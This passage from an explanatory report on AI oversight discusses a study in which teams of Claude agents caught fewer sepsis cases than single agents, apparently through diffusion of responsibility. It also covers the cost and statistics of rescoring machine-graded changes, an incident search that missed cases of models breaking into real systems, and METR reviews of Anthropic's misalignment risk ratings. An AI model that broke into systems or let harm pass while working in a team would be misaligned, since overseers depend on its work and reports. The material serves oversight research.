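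The instructions set two targets: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both targets. The share of cases caught therefore mainly shows which target the agents favoured, not how skilled they were.

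With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company cannot assume that a model with a good record on its own will behave the same way in a team.

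Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Across all the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher for teams with a lead than for ordinary teams, and 32 points higher for teams with both.

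Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' advantage over teams shrank from 24 points to 4. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap, although the model that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts had access to each program's results. The explanation fit the news task less well, and all the agents were Claude models.

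This evidence supports making one agent responsible for all ten items on the release checklist, with permission to fix what it finds. No people took part, so it does not show that naming a human overseer would have the same effect. The recommendation to name one comes from flight simulations, where accountability for accuracy helped students but did little for professional pilots. Making someone responsible may also work for different reasons in people and AI agents. An AI agent acting as safety lead has no career to protect, so clear instructions and the power to act on them probably matter more than fear of blame.

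### Four arrangements compared

Suppose the shop's agents produce 10,000 changes a year, and an overseer needs 20 minutes to score each change properly or one minute to look over a completed checklist and approve it.

| Arrangement | Overseer's hours per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer scores everything | 3,333 | Reviews become superficial as output grows |
| The agent scores and the overseer approves | 167 | The agent rates its own work, and the overseer approves from habit |
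| A second model scores | Almost none | The model may share the agent's blind spots, and nobody measures its errors |
| Machines score everything and the overseer blindly rescores 300 | 100 | The sample misses rare errors, and finds others only after release |

Running a model grader is cheap by comparison. Even at ten cents per rating, which is far more than model graders have cost on medical answers, rating the four judged items on all 10,000 changes would cost $4,000.

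Having the agent score and the overseer approve looks like the worst choice, because it uses a person's time on the kind of check that the paid testers did badly. Using a second model alone is cheaper and probably safer, but the company would not know how often the model was wrong.

Blind rescoring, in which the overseer scores a change without seeing the machines' answers, provides that information. If the overseer also decides on the riskiest 5% of changes before release, the total rises by 167 hours to 267, which is still only 8% of the time needed to score everything.

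The case for scoring blind comes from research on people, such as the sleep experts who corrected a program's labels. Code may be different, since a reviewer can run it to settle a doubt, but running it won't show whether the documentation is clear (item 9).

### What 300 correct scores prove

Suppose the overseer rescores 300 changes chosen at random and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the machines' scores are wrong, the chance of this result is

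(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of scores are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so an overseer who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives approximately the same limit.) But a set of 10,000 scores could still include about 100 wrong ones.

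If one score in 1,000 is wrong, the sample will contain no errors 74% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the overseer would have to rescore about 3,000 changes and find no errors, which would take 1,000 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer notices every wrong score in the sample. If the overseer notices only a share *c* of them, the limit becomes roughly

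1% / c

If an overseer who notices half of the errors finds none in 300 changes, the company can rule out only error rates above 2%, or 200 wrong scores. An overseer who noticed 13.6%, like the paid testers, could find none even if 7% of the scores were wrong. Scoring from scratch should catch more errors than approving a request in the middle of other work, but the company needs to measure this. It can do so by adding changes with known faults to the sample and keeping them away from customers.

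Machine errors also tend to cluster. A grader might be right about nearly everything but always wrong about changes to the customer database. If these make up 0.5% of all changes, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none (0.995³⁰⁰). The overseer should therefore sample extra cases from rare and risky types. It also makes sense to sample mainly from changes that scored 10, because putting a faulty page in front of customers after a wrong pass is worse than the delay caused by a wrong fail.

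Rescoring a random sample cannot reveal cases missing from the list it was drawn from. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used AI agents to find the relevant records, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while collecting records to share with the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident among the missed tests, which no amount of rescoring the original 141,000 records would have revealed.

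### When a developer rates its own risk

AI developers also rate themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, or models acting against their developers' intentions. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web. Claude reviews the assessment in a section of the report, so one of the reviewers belongs to the family of models under review.

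METR gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

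If both raters had only ticked a box, they would have seemed to agree completely. But METR's reason for the rating weakens as models become more capable, while a reason based on good safeguards might not. The second rater on a release checklist should also give a reason for each judged item, so that the overseer can tell when a yes is about to stop being justified.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and covers the risk from AI that speeds up research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the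 company's own early warning threshold. Two raters can therefore reach different results using the same threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence nobody else can repeat the rating.

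A more basic objection to treating these reviews as a second scoring of the same checklist is that two raters who disagree about whether a model might try to escape human control may be answering different questions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure this risk. Raters who disagree about item 3 of the release checklist, by contrast, can search the code for the password.
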